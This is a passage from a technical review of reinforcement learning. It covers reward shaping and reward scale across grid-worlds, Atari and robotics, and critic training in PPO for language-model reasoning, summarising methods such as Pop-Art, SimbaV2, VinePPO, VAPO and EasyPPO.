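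Another possibility is that the critic could not learn V − Φ from a 5 × 5 window, because the potential depends on where the agent is in the whole grid. Suppose the wall is near the start and the agent has passed it. If the agent faces the right way, it may see only empty floor both 8 steps and 4 steps from the goal. If it heads straight for the goal, the true values of these two positions differ by about 0.03, but their potentials differ by 0.33. The critic has to give both positions the same number, so its error is roughly ten times as large with shaping as without.

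Khabibullaev and Dandekar name this hypothesis but do not test it, and the evidence is mixed. Shaping did worse on SimpleCrossing when the view was smaller, as the hypothesis predicts, but the comparison was exploratory. Their pre-registered test of view size used the number of steps from the barrier to the goal and found no clear effect. The same ambiguity exists on LavaCrossing, where all ten agents with the small view and the shortest-path potential learned. Khabibullaev and Dandekar also mention the scale of the shaping terms after normalisation as a possible cause.

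One experiment would add the distance to the goal to the critic's inputs and leave the policy's inputs unchanged. If the critic's limited input causes the loops, they should disappear. The gain on LavaCrossing might also shrink, because a critic that subtracts the potential Φ accurately leaves PPO with nearly the same updates as the unshaped reward. The shaping may keep guiding the policy throughout training because the critic cannot observe Φ. The existing runs cannot show whether approximation error helped on one task, hurt on the other, or did neither.

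A broader comparison suggests that exploration and planning explain part of the effect of shaping but leave much of it unexplained. In *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) trained PPO and DQN on 77 shaped versions of 33 MiniGrid environments and used their effective horizon to predict how shaping would change the training time. Predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. The effective horizon does not account for how a network generalises between similar states, so value fitting could explain some of the remaining variation, as could chance differences between runs.

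### Shifting and scaling a potential

Adding a constant to a potential changes neither the optimal policy nor the preferences between ordinary states that the potential expresses. Müller and Kudenko, in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, show that it can still decide whether Q-learning succeeds in a reasonable time. If every entry in the table starts at Q₀, the first update raises an entry only if

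shaped reward > (1 − γ)Q₀

A useful potential should put the rewards for steps towards better states above this threshold and the rewards for other steps below it. Adding b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every non-final state adds b to the reward for every ordinary step. If ordinary steps earn r before shaping, the right choice is b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r.

The experiment used a square grid with γ = 0.95 and a potential based on the distance to the goal. With a goal reward and initial values of −1, 0 or 1, only the matching value of the constant b led to the best route within 250,000 steps. The potential was a perfect guide in every case, but the learner could not use it with the wrong constant.

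With a penalty of −1 per step and the matching constant, some runs learned very quickly and others not at all. For a table of zeros, b is 1, so the potential falls by 20 everywhere except in final states. This turns the step penalty back into a goal reward, now worth 19. But Müller and Kudenko also set the potential to zero when an episode ran out of time, so a time-out earned about as much as reaching the goal. Some agents kept returning to the place where an earlier episode had timed out.

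Multiplying the potential by a constant cannot replace the shift. The step into the goal earns the goal reward minus the potential of the state before it, so a large positive potential makes reaching the goal look bad, while a large negative one makes every ending look good, including a wrong one. With a goal reward of 1 and a value table initialized to zero, the potential has to stay between 0 and 1. With a step penalty, no potential works, because entering the goal earns the same −1 as any other step.

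In these grid experiments the learner uses a table, so the benefit of the right constant comes from exploration. Müller and Kudenko also trained DQN on two standard control tasks, where the cause is less clear. In Mountain Car, a car with a weak engine has to build up momentum to climb a hill, and each step gives a reward of −1. The agent solved the task reliably only with b = 0 and b = 1, and it did best with b = 1. In Cart Pole, the agent receives a reward of 1 for each step it keeps a pole balanced. Values of b at or below zero helped, while positive values led to almost complete failure.

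With b = 1, the shift in Mountain Car cancels the reward of −1 per step, so the network's near-zero initial outputs no longer make untried actions look better or worse than they should. The shift also removes most of a large offset from the values. Without it, an agent that fails for a full 200 steps has a discounted return of about −87, and the network has to learn that offset as well as the small differences between actions. Because the same constant improves exploration and makes the values easier to fit, the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

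Shifting by a constant also works differently in PPO than in Q-learning. In Q-learning, the starting values directly affect which action the learner tries next, but in PPO a separate policy chooses the actions. That may be one reason the constant mattered so much in Müller and Kudenko's grids but did not stop the loops in Khabibullaev and Dandekar's.

### Novelty bonuses in Montezuma's Revenge

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent must make a long sequence of precise moves before it scores any points. Researchers often add an intrinsic reward, a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. One popular version, random network distillation (RND), trains one network to imitate a second network with fixed random weights and uses the imitation error as the bonus. The error is large in states the agent has rarely seen and shrinks as they become familiar. Such a bonus can change the optimal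 policy. With RND, agents in this game have learned to seek out danger, which researchers call "dancing with skulls".

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared plain RND with three earlier methods that use its bonus but preserve the optimal policy. All three ended with lower scores, for different reasons.

Potential-based intrinsic motivation adds bonuses during the episode and subtracts them all on the last step, which makes the reward equivalent in theory to the original. Because of discounting, the deduction for each bonus has to grow by a factor of 1/γ for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99 and episodes of up to 4,500 steps, the total factor reaches about 10¹⁹. Forbes and colleagues observed rewards of that size, after which the agent stood still and never scored. They ran each of two versions only once, but the arithmetic makes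 it clear that the original problem is a reward too large to train on, rather than exploration or the critic's capacity.

Generalized reward matching cancels each bonus after a fixed delay. The best delay was a single step, which avoids the explosion, but the method still did significantly worse than RND in each of two versions, with ten runs per version (p = 0.009 and p = 0.031). This may be because a critic can learn to expect the cancellation. The potential then stops influencing the policy, while the plain RND bonus keeps rewarding exploration as long as the agent finds new states.

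Policy-invariant explicit shaping fades the bonus out, here by the middle of training. Scores were good at first, fell sharply as the bonus approached zero and never recovered. The final difference from RND just missed significance (p = 0.059, with 20 runs of each). The timing suggests that the agent still depended on the bonus, but the scores alone do not show whether it had stopped exploring or its networks had failed to adjust to the changed reward.

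Forbes and colleagues' own method, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping, changes the bonus only if the bonus would reverse the order of two actions. Separate critics estimate the game score and the future bonuses. If an action looks worse than average for the score but the bonus would make it attractive, the method lowers the bonus just enough to prevent that. All versions did significantly better than the fading bonus, and one that introduced the corrections gradually also beat plain RND (p = 0.038). The proof that the method preserves the optimal policy assumes accurate value functions and a learner that settles only on stable policies. In the game, the corrections relied on the critics' estimates, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of those estimates.

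### Experiments that limit the role of exploration

A designer who has no good potential can use the learner's own value estimates. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, set

Φ(s) = η × max Q(s, a)

where Q is the current estimate, the maximum is over actions, and η sets the strength. The potential changes as the estimates improve. In a 7 × 7 grid with known rules, they computed the values by repeated sweeps over all states, with no exploration and no neural network. The best η reduced the number of sweeps by about 20 per cent. Shaping can therefore speed up the spread of value information even when neither exploration nor approximation plays any part.

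They also added the method to DQN and trained it on 40 Atari games for 10 million steps. The score improved by more than 10 per cent in 21 games and got worse in 6. These counts are probably too favourable, because Adamczyk and colleagues chose the best of six values of η for each game from only five runs per value. Across all games, the best value was about 2, far above the limit in their convergence proof, (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), which is 0.005 at the discount factor they used. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a review of rewards that change during training, lists the relation between the speed of such changes and the learner's stability as an unresolved problem.

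The Atari gains have several possible causes. For a simple learner that estimates state values, Adamczyk and colleagues prove that the method has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by 1 + η and dividing the rewards by the same factor. At η = 2, this triples the learning rate and cuts the rewards to a third, so a better-tuned learning rate might have produced part of the gain. The method could also make the values easier to fit. If training converges, the state values shrink to a third while the differences between actions stay the same, so those differences become three times as large relative to the values. DQN also collects its own data, so any change in its estimates changes what it explores.

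Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, added a constant to every reward. A negative constant makes a network whose outputs start near zero overestimate the value of untried actions, which helped agents that could explore. A positive constant makes it underestimate them, which helped agents trained on recorded data. These agents cannot test their estimates for actions missing from the data, so they do better to avoid those actions. This second benefit cannot come from exploration. It comes from the values that the network assigns where it has no data, so it does not show that a network can represent one set of values better than the other. In tasks that can end, such a constant may also change the optimal policy.

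A related method comes closer to isolating how well the network can fit the values. In tasks that never end, *Reward Centering* (2024) subtracts the average reward from each reward, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. With an average reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, this removes an offset of 100 from every value, so the network mainly has to learn the differences between states and actions. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) found that centering improved or maintained the performance of every algorithm tested, with average gains of 8.5 to 158 per cent on simulated robotics tasks. The smaller offset is a plausible reason for the gains, but better exploration may have contributed, because the agents collected their own data and centering changes how optimistic their initial estimates are.

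## Controlled experiments on reward scale

Multiplying every reward by the same positive constant does not change the ranking of policies, a critic's relative approximation error, how far ahead a learner must look, or how often random behaviour reaches the goal. If the constant still changes how well an agent learns, the cause must lie in the learner's own settings, such as its learning rate and initial values.

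### Why a neural network is sensitive to scale

A Q-learning table that starts at zero is not sensitive to reward scale. If all rewards are 100 times larger, every TD error and every table entry is 100 times larger throughout training, so scaling does not change the ranking of actions at any step. A neural network can be sensitive to scale because its random initial weights and fixed learning rate do not grow with the rewards.

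Consider a critic with only two weights, w and u, whose output is their product, in a state with true value c. Under the squared error ½(wu − c)², the gradient is (wu − c)u for w and (wu − c)w for u. If the weights start out equal, both approach √c, and near that point each step with learning rate α multiplies the remaining error by about

1 − 2αc

With α = 0.01 and c = 1, the error shrinks by 2 per cent per step. With c = 0.001 it shrinks by 0.002 per cent, so training takes about 1,000 times as long. With c = 1,000 each step multiplies the error by −19, so training diverges.

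van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, make the same argument for networks in general. Updates to the last layer grow in proportion to the training targets, which is appropriate because its weights have to grow in that proportion too. An update to the layers below depends on the error multiplied by the last layer's weights. Both grow with the targets, so doubling the rewards quadruples those updates.

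Common safeguards change this problem without removing it. Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its size, so the weights move about the same distance per step at any reward scale. This prevents huge steps when rewards are large, but the weights then have to move farther in total, which takes more steps. Many actor-critic programs also cap the length of the combined gradient of the policy and the critic. If rewards grow a thousandfold, the policy's part of that gradient grows a thousandfold and the critic's part up to a millionfold, so the policy gets a much smaller share of each capped update.

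### Reward clipping and Pop-Art

In 2015, DQN learned to play many Atari games with the same settings. Reward sizes differ greatly between these games. A point in Pong is worth 1, while eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can earn 1,600. DQN therefore clipped every reward to the range from −1 to 1.

Clipping shrinks large rewards more than small ones, so it can change which behaviour is best. An agent with clipped rewards maximises how often it scores instead of how many points it scores. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, it gets the same reward for eating a ghost as for eating a pellet.

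Van Hasselt and colleagues wanted to train on the true scores, and proposed a method called Pop-Art, short for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets". The critic's estimate takes the form

σ(w·h + b) + μ

where h is the output of the last hidden layer, w and b are the weights and offset of the final layer, and μ and σ track the mean and spread of the targets. For each new target Y, the algorithm takes three steps:

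1. It moves μ a fraction β of the way towards Y, moves a running average ν of the squared targets a fraction β towards Y², and sets σ = √(ν − μ²).
2. It replaces w with (σ_old/σ_new)w and b with (σ_old b + μ_old − μ_new)/σ_new, so that the critic's estimates for all states stay exactly as they were.
3. It takes a gradient step to bring w·h + b closer to the normalised target, (Y − μ)/σ.

Suppose μ is 0, σ is 1 and β is 0.01, and a target of 100 arrives in a state where the critic's estimate is 0.5. The mean rises to 1 and σ to 10, which makes the normalised target 9.9. Without the second step, the estimate would jump from 0.5 to 10 × 0.5 + 1 = 6, and the estimates for all other states would shift too. The second step changes the normalised output to −0.05, so the estimate stays at 10 × (−0.05) + 1 = 0.5. The error in the gradient step is then about 10 instead of 99.5. A normalised target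 cannot exceed √((1 − β)/β), which is 9.95 here, however large the original target is.

Across 57 Atari games, the range covering 95 per cent of typical gradient sizes spanned more than six orders of magnitude with unclipped rewards, almost four with clipped rewards and less than two with Pop-Art. No single learning rate could suit all the games with unclipped rewards alone. With Pop-Art and unclipped rewards, the agent did at least as well as with clipping in 32 of the 57 games. The median difference was 0.4 per cent and the mean was 34 per cent.

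This comparison does not isolate scale, because the two agents also learned from different rewards. In Ms. Pac-Man, the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher. In Time Pilot, it learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earns many points and leads to the next level, but the agent trained on clipped rewards shot at anything that moved and ended with a higher score. The clipped reward was less faithful to the game's scoring, but it worked better in Time Pilot for agents with a short horizon, which Van Hasselt and colleagues put at a dozen or so seconds for the γ of 0.99 that both agents used.

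### Where learning breaks down

A cleaner test multiplies the rewards and changes nothing else. Luo (2026) ran such tests in *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, using Catch, a small game in which a paddle has to catch a falling ball. The learners included A2C, a simpler relative of PPO, and Disco103, an update rule that other researchers had found by automated search. Disco103 carries a memory of the training so far from one update to the next, and Luo also tested it with this memory reset to zero after every update. The table gives scores near the end of training, where 0 is random play and 1 is perfect play. Each score is a trimmed average of 12 runs.

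| Learner | Rewards × 0.001 | Original rewards | Rewards × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| A2C with Pop-Art | 0.01 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Disco103 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Disco103 without memory | 0.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A2C learns the game almost perfectly at the original reward scale and learns nothing at the largest or smallest scale, although the best policy is the same at all three. Pop-Art fixes the failure only at the largest scale. Luo checked that the program's lower limit on σ never took effect, so a more likely reason for the remaining failure is that Pop-Art normalises the critic's targets but not the entropy bonus. The bonus's coefficient stays at 0.01 even when a catch is worth only 0.001, so random play may raise the training objective more than catching the ball does.

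Disco103 tolerated small rewards because of its memory. Without it, the score already fell to 0.18 when the rewards were a tenth of their original size. Luo also took the memory of a learner trained at one scale and held it fixed in a new learner. With rewards multiplied by 0.001, the new learner scored 0.93 with a memory from the same scale and 0.02 with one from a scale a million times larger. The memory therefore contains information about the size of the rewards. Results at this scale vary a lot, though. The ordinary Disco103 scored 0.68 in this second experiment and 0.83 in the table.

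The usable range also depends on the task. In a version of Catch with longer episodes, Disco103 without memory scored 0.34 with the original rewards and 0.996 when they were ten times larger. An experimenter who tried only the original rewards could easily conclude that the task itself was too hard. In simplified versions of two Atari games, A2C kept 77 per cent of its reward rate in Breakout when the rewards were 100 times smaller, but lost more than 99 per cent in Freeway when they were only ten times smaller.

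### Rewards that grow during training

In *Reward Inflation*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) increased the scale gradually, multiplying each new reward by a factor that grew by 2 per cent every 100,000 steps. By the end of training, the factor had reached about 1.8 in simulated robotics tasks, which ran for 3 million steps, and 7.2 in Atari games, which ran for 10 million.

This changes the relative sizes of rewards as well as their overall scale, because the agents learn from a replay buffer, a store of up to a million past steps, and each stored reward keeps the factor it had when the agent collected it. In a full buffer, the newest reward for an event is 1.02¹⁰ = 1.22 times as large as the oldest for the same event. Recent rewards and penalties therefore count for more than older ones. If two actions both earn 1, the one the agent tried more recently can look up to 22 per cent better.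 The critic also has to keep raising its estimates as the rewards grow, so its errors and gradients shrink less as training goes on.

With DQN on 30 Atari games, inflation raised the average score relative to human players by 11.5 per cent, from 219.5 to 244.8. Clipping the rewards to −1, 0 or 1 before inflation had already removed the differences in scale between games. On eight robotics tasks in the MuJoCo simulator, Lee and colleagues used soft actor-critic (SAC), a method that learns from a replay buffer and includes an entropy bonus. The average score rose by 18.5 per cent, from 68.6 to 81.3, but on a scale where 0 is the worst method in the comparison and 100 is the best.

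The gains in actual return were smaller and less consistent across tasks. Return rose by 16 per cent on Walker2d and 17 per cent on Swimmer, but fell by 9 per cent on Ant. Even with the best inflation rate for each task, chosen after seeing the results, the average improvement was 5.4 per cent. A faster inflation rate of 10 per cent lowered the overall score to 46.6, and deflation of 2 per cent lowered it to 36.8.

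Further comparisons suggest that the emphasis on recent experience explains much of the benefit. Raising the learning rate on the same schedule lowered the score to 59.2, so larger updates alone do not help. Drawing recent steps from the buffer more often, with the rewards unchanged, raised the score to 76.8 and gave about two thirds of the gain from inflation. Inflation also reduced the share of dormant neurons, units in the network that always output zero. But the 10 per cent rate left the fewest dormant neurons and still did badly, and methods for reviving them did not improve performance consistently.

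Lee and colleagues also tested a Q-table on FrozenLake, a grid with slippery ice and holes. Inflation of 50 per cent per 100,000 steps raised the success rate from 48 to 58 per cent. The table started at zero, so a constant factor could not have made any difference, and there were no network gradients to improve. The gain must come from the change in scale over time. Inflation also emphasises the recent past, so when Lee and colleagues added a small reward near the start and a larger one farther away, high inflation rates led more runs to settle for the small one.

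### Return normalisation and why SimbaV2 does not centre rewards

Other methods try to keep the scale constant. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduced SimbaV2, a network design combined with SAC. SimbaV2 keeps a running discounted total of the rewards and divides each reward by the larger of two numbers: the standard deviation of this total, and the largest total so far divided by the highest return the critic can represent. Suppose the standard deviation is 20, the largest total is 1,000 and the critic can represent returns up to 5. The method then divides rewards by 200, because dividing by 20 would produce returns as high as 50, ten times the critic's limit.

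SimbaV2 divides the rewards but does not subtract their average, because a shift can change the best policy in tasks that end. In the corridor, an extreme case, every step earns −1, so subtracting the average would leave a reward of zero everywhere and give the learner no reason to reach the goal. Reward centring is therefore meant for tasks that never end.

Pop-Art subtracts an average from the critic's targets and adds it back in the final estimate. This leaves the rewards, and so the task, unchanged. A designer can therefore remove a large offset from what the network has to output without risking a change in the best policy.

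### Categorical critics

SimbaV2 also replaces the squared error. Its critic is categorical, which means that it outputs a probability for each of a fixed set of possible returns, and its value estimate is the average of those returns under these probabilities. In a simple version, which Disco103 uses, the training target for a value of 2.3 puts a weight of 0.7 on the return 2 and 0.3 on the return 3. The critic learns by minimising the cross-entropy between its probabilities and the target weights. If p is its probability for one of the returns and q is the target weight, the gradient with respect to the corresponding network output is

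p − q

This is always between −1 and 1, however large the rewards are. That may be why Disco103 worked with rewards of 1,000 even without its memory.

A categorical critic still needs rewards of a suitable size. If the true value lies outside the critic's range, the closest it can output is the nearest end of that range. Tiny values all fall between the same two points and produce almost identical targets. With points at 0 and 1, the target weights for values of 0.001 and 0.002 differ by only 0.001. Designers therefore usually combine categorical critics with some form of return normalisation.

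Lee and colleagues removed parts of SimbaV2 one at a time and measured the average score over 57 control tasks. The score fell from 0.892 to 0.852 without reward scaling, and to 0.846 with squared error in place of the categorical loss. With three runs per task, the error margins are 0.04 to 0.06, so the exact sizes of the drops are uncertain. The drops were largest on the five MuJoCo tasks, where rewards vary a lot. On those tasks, the score fell from 1.617 to 1.395 without scaling and to 1.343 with squared error. On seven hard tasks from another benchmark, neither change lowered the score by more than about 0.02.

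Removing only the limit on the largest return lowered the average to 0.868. Without that limit, training collapses when an agent succeeds almost every time, as in balancing a pole on a cart. The agent's returns then hardly vary, and dividing them by their tiny standard deviation pushes them out of the critic's range.

### Uneven scale across tasks

When one network learns several tasks, the relative scales of their rewards also matter. If a critic is off by 10 per cent on a value of 1 in one task and on a value of 100 in another, the squared errors are 0.01 and 100, so the second task contributes 10,000 times as much to the loss. The units therefore favour the second task, even if the designer did not intend it. *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (Nauman, Cygan and colleagues, 2025) describes this as an implicit ranking of the tasks.

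To prevent this, they divide each task's rewards by the agent's largest return on that task so far, with a correction for the entropy bonus, and train a categorical critic. These divisors affect only how much each task influences the shared network's training.

Nauman and colleagues compared three critics on nine tasks with a simulated humanoid. With plain squared error, losses and gradients varied widely in size between tasks. Normalising the returns partly reduced this variation, and adding the categorical loss balanced the tasks better and led to higher scores. But they attributed about 60 per cent of the full method's improvement to its larger, better-regularised network. Reward scale was therefore an obstacle to learning many tasks at once, but not the main one.

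### Is scale a fault of the learner?

Sensitivity to a constant scale factor is largely a defect of the training program, and we can learn little about the reward from it. If a designer multiplies all rewards by 1,000, both numbers that SimbaV2 can divide them by also grow a thousandfold, so the agent learns from practically the same rewards as before. For such a learner, all positive multiples of a reward are equally learnable, so the designer can choose whichever units are convenient.

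The scale of the critic's inputs can also make learning difficult. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?*, studied robots that keep a pretrained policy fixed and learn small corrections to its actions. The critic receives the sum of the original action and the correction, which is typically scaled down to about a tenth, so it has trouble distinguishing better corrections from worse ones. Multiplying the rewards would not make them easier to distinguish. Normalising the activations inside the critic made learning much faster on three simulated tasks, most of all on PegInsertionSide, where the robot has to insert a peg into a hole. On that task, learning failed entirely if the critic had no initial data from the pretrained policy.

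Normalisation can also lower performance. In the MuJoCo experiments of *Reward Inflation*, dividing rewards by the running standard deviation of the returns lowered SAC's return from 15,241 to 11,877 on HalfCheetah and from 5,826 to 4,451 on Humanoid. SAC's standard settings may already have suited the original rewards. A changing divisor also rescales the rewards during training, which can create the same kind of inconsistency as inflation if the agent stores the divided rewards.

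The objection is weakest where the scale is uneven within a single task. Van Hasselt and colleagues tested a simple case without reinforcement learning. They trained a network to convert binary numbers below 1,024 into ordinary ones, but every thousandth example had the answer 65,535. Plain gradient descent needed such a small learning rate to remain stable on the rare large target that it barely improved on the other examples. Normalising the targets allowed faster learning, but without the output-preserving step, each large target made the estimates for the small ones worse. Pop-Art, which combines normalisation with that step, did much better than either method.

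Pop-Art protects small estimates from sudden disruption, but it cannot make small differences larger relative to big ones. Suppose a delivery robot earns 1 for a delivery and −1,000 for a crash, and one training target in a thousand is a crash while the rest are close to 1. The standard deviation is then about 32, so normalisation shrinks a difference of 1 between two routine choices to 0.03. A categorical critic has a similar problem because its range must include −1,000. With 101 evenly spaced points between −1,000 and 0, a difference of 1 moves the target by only a tenth of the gap between neighbouring points.

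The designer could reduce the crash penalty to 50, which lowers the standard deviation to about 1.6 and makes the routine differences about 20 times larger after normalisation. But this also raises the crash risk below which an extra delivery is worth attempting, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50.

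## Reports from language-model training runs that use a critic

A language model may write thousands of tokens on a mathematics problem before a program checks its final answer and returns a reward of 1 or 0. PPO's critic has to predict that reward from every prefix (the prompt plus the text written so far). Several teams have reported how accurate these predictions are and what happens to training when they are poor.

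### One reward and thousands of prefixes

Developers usually set γ to 1 for language models, so the value of a prefix is the chance that the current policy will go on to answer correctly. This chance can jump when the model finds the key step, but the training data contain only one finished answer, which gives the critic the same target of 0 or 1 at every prefix. The noise in these targets would average out if each prefix occurred many times, as each cell does for a learner in the corridor, but a long prefix almost never occurs twice, so the critic has to generalise from similar prefixes.

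Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, found that critics tend to predict nearly the same value throughout an answer. They estimated the true values by having the model continue many times from the same prefix. These estimates often changed sharply from one step to the next while the critic's predictions hardly moved. Part of their explanation is that the squared error on an answer with reward R splits in two:

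average of (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + average of (vₜ − v̄)²

Here vₜ is the prediction at token t and v̄ is its average over the answer. The last term penalises any variation in the prediction within the answer. If the critic predicts 0.2 for the first half of a correct answer and 0.8 for the second half, after the key step, its error is 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34, while a constant prediction of 0.5 would have an error of 0.25.

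This penalty cannot be the whole explanation, because the true values still give the lowest error on average over many answers. A critic that predicts 0.5 from the start also predicts 0.5 on all the answers that never reach the key step. Li and colleagues' other explanation is that neighbouring prefixes, which differ by one token, produce nearly the same gradient during training, so a long answer pushes thousands of predictions in the same direction at once. When they trained the critic on only three well-separated prefixes per answer, its error fell by 36, 11 and 21 per cent at points 30, 60 and 90 per cent of the way through the answer. This also produced better policies for models of two sizes.

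### Good average fit, poor ranking of steps

The usual measure of a critic's fit is explained variance:

1 − (variance of the critic's errors) / (variance of what it predicts)

A perfect critic scores 1 and a constant prediction scores 0. A negative score means that the critic is worse than a constant.

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, showed that a critic can have high explained variance and still be of little use. They trained models on mathematics problems and computed near-exact values by sampling 256 continuations from each reasoning step. The critics' explained variance was between 0.7 and 0.9. But when the researchers sampled five possible next steps from the same point, the critics picked the best one at close to chance level for most of training. Their errors also grew towards the end of an answer, perhaps because later steps vary more and resemble the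 training data less.

A simple example shows how both findings can hold. Suppose the model's chance of success is about 0.9 on half the problems and about 0.1 on the other half, and that a good step raises it by 0.1 while a bad step lowers it by 0.1. A critic that predicts from the problem's difficulty alone explains 94 per cent of the variance in the values, but it gives good and bad steps the same value. At low λ, PPO depends on the differences in value between steps, because a TD error subtracts one prediction from the next. Kazemnejad and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.95 to 1 for PPO and settled on 1, where the critic supplies only a baseline.

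VinePPO, the method Kazemnejad and colleagues propose, replaces the critic with nine sampled continuations from each step. This is practical because restarting from a prefix only requires feeding the text back into the model. Each training iteration took up to twice as long as with PPO for a model with 7 billion parameters, and up to five times as long for one with 1.1 billion. Even so, VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time with the larger model and a third with the smaller one. Both methods used the same reward, so better advantage estimates made it easier to learn from.

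### Why PPO failed on long answers

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a model to reason at length, but its answers became shorter and its accuracy fell. They traced this to the common practice of initializing the critic as a copy of a reward model, which has learned to score only complete answers and gives low scores to unfinished text. The critic's predictions therefore rise as an answer goes on, and each rise produces a positive TD error. Early tokens have more of these errors ahead of them, so they receive the largest advantages. PPO then favours early tokens, and answers shrink.

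Another problem was the critic's training target. With λ = 0.95, only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6 per cent, of the final reward reaches a token 100 steps earlier. The rest of the target comes from the critic's own predictions.

Yuan and colleagues made two changes to PPO. The first, which they call value pretraining, was to train the critic on answers from a fixed policy before updating the policy. The second was to set λ to 1 for the critic's targets and keep it below 1 for the policy. On problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), PPO scored 5.6 per cent, GRPO 35.8 and the modified PPO 41.9. Setting the policy's λ to 1 as well lowered the score to 29.4, so here the policy gained from relying on the critic's predictions. Ahmadian and colleagues had found the opposite when training on human preferences.

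Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, combined value pretraining and the separate λ with five other changes and raised the score on the 2024 AIME from 5 to 60. When they removed the changes one at a time, the score fell to 11 without value pretraining and to 33 without the separate λ. No other removal lowered the score by more than 15 points. The reward in all these runs came from checking the final answer, so a designer who saw only the score of 5 could easily have blamed the reward when the fault was in the critic's initial values.

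### Prompts with noisy returns

Even a well-initialised critic can become unstable later. Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, attribute part of the problem to differences in how much rewards vary from prompt to prompt. Their argument starts from the critic's gradient. Let the prediction for a prompt be V = w·h, where h is the output of the last hidden layer and w holds the final weights. For a sampled return R, the loss ½(V − R)² has the gradient (V − R)h with respect to w. If μ is the average return for that prompt,

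V − R = (V − μ) + (μ − R)

Squaring this gives a cross term, 2(V − μ)(μ − R), which averages to zero because R averages to μ. The average squared length of the gradient is therefore

‖h‖² × [(V − μ)² + Var(R)]

The first term in the brackets is the prediction error and the second is return noise. The noise doesn't change the best prediction, because the average gradient is (V − μ)h, which is zero at V = μ. But each update uses a limited batch, so the noise does not fully cancel.

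Suppose the critic is off by 0.05 on each of two coding prompts, and the scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 on one and 0.02 on the other. If h has the same length for both, the bracket is 32 times as large for the noisier prompt (0.0925 against 0.0029), even though the critic's error is the same. About 97 per cent of the noisier prompt's figure is noise. This share grows as training succeeds, because the prediction error shrinks while the noise remains. Zhou and colleagues measured gradients at three points in a coding run and found that noisier prompts produced larger gradients, especially later in training.

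Their remedy divides each prompt's critic loss by the standard deviation of its sampled returns, with a lower limit on that deviation to avoid huge weights. With their coding limit of 0.075, the ratio in the example falls from 32 to about 2. This method weights each prompt separately, unlike Pop-Art, which rescales the targets for all states together.

The weights can introduce a bias, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, because the same answers determine both the weight and the target. With right-or-wrong rewards, their recommended limit gives a group with no successes about twice the weight of a group with one. If half the groups of 16 answers to a hard prompt contain one success and the other half contain none, the true average is 0.031 but the weighted average is 0.021, so the critic would learn a value about a third too low.

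EasyPPO also splits each batch into four critic updates. Developers cap the length of each gradient, so one extreme answer can shrink the contribution of the other answers in its update. With smaller updates, an extreme answer affects fewer others, but each update averages out less noise. In coding runs without the noise weighting, training collapsed and did not recover with four updates per batch, but recovered from a drop with a single update. With the weighting, both versions kept their gains.

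### Leaving out truncated answers

Answers in these coding runs were limited to 32,768 tokens. The reward for an answer cut off at the limit is a poor guide to the quality of its reasoning, so many developers exclude such answers from training. With PPO, it matters whether they exclude them only from the policy's updates or from the critic's as well.

If the policy learns only from finished answers and the critic predicts b, the average update is

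gradient of E[R | finished] + (E[R | finished] − b) × gradient of log P(finished)

A critic trained on all answers predicts the overall average reward. If finished answers earn more than that average, the last term pushes the policy to finish more often. A critic trained only on finished answers predicts E[R | finished], so the last term vanishes, and the policy improves its reward among finished answers no matter how few there are. By that standard, a policy that finishes one answer in ten with an average score of 0.8 ranks above one that finishes nine in ten with an average of 0.6, even though its overall average is 0.08 and the other's is 0.54.

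Training can stop maximising a reward function even though the function is still correct. Zhou and colleagues saw this in a coding run. When they excluded truncated answers from the training of both the policy and the critic, the reward among finished answers rose while the share of truncated answers approached 100 per cent. Keeping truncated answers in the critic's training worked better, but a mathematics run still collapsed later.

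### EasyPPO's results

EasyPPO combines the noise weighting, the smaller critic updates and the filter applied only to the policy. Zhou and colleagues compared it with PPO, PPO with only the filter, VAPO and a version with a categorical critic. The coding task gives graded scores, and in the search task the model answers questions using a search engine. The table shows each method's best validation score during training, out of 100.

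| Task | PPO | Best of the other three methods | EasyPPO | EasyPPO's gain over PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 12.90 | 13.91 | 14.82 | 14.9% |
| Mathematics | 64.06 | 63.13 | 65.52 | 2.3% |
| Search | 39.48 | 42.33 | 43.22 | 9.5% |

These figures come from one run per method and task. The gain in mathematics is 1.46 points on a 30-question exam, or less than half a question, so another run could easily reverse it. The figures are also best scores, so they don't show that PPO's accuracy on the search task later fell almost to zero, while EasyPPO kept its gains.

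Stability is therefore the more important claim, and Zhou and colleagues repeated only the coding comparison to test it. Two of the three runs with only the filter collapsed, while none of the three EasyPPO runs did. If the two collapses had fallen at random among the six runs, both would have been in the filter-only group one time in five.

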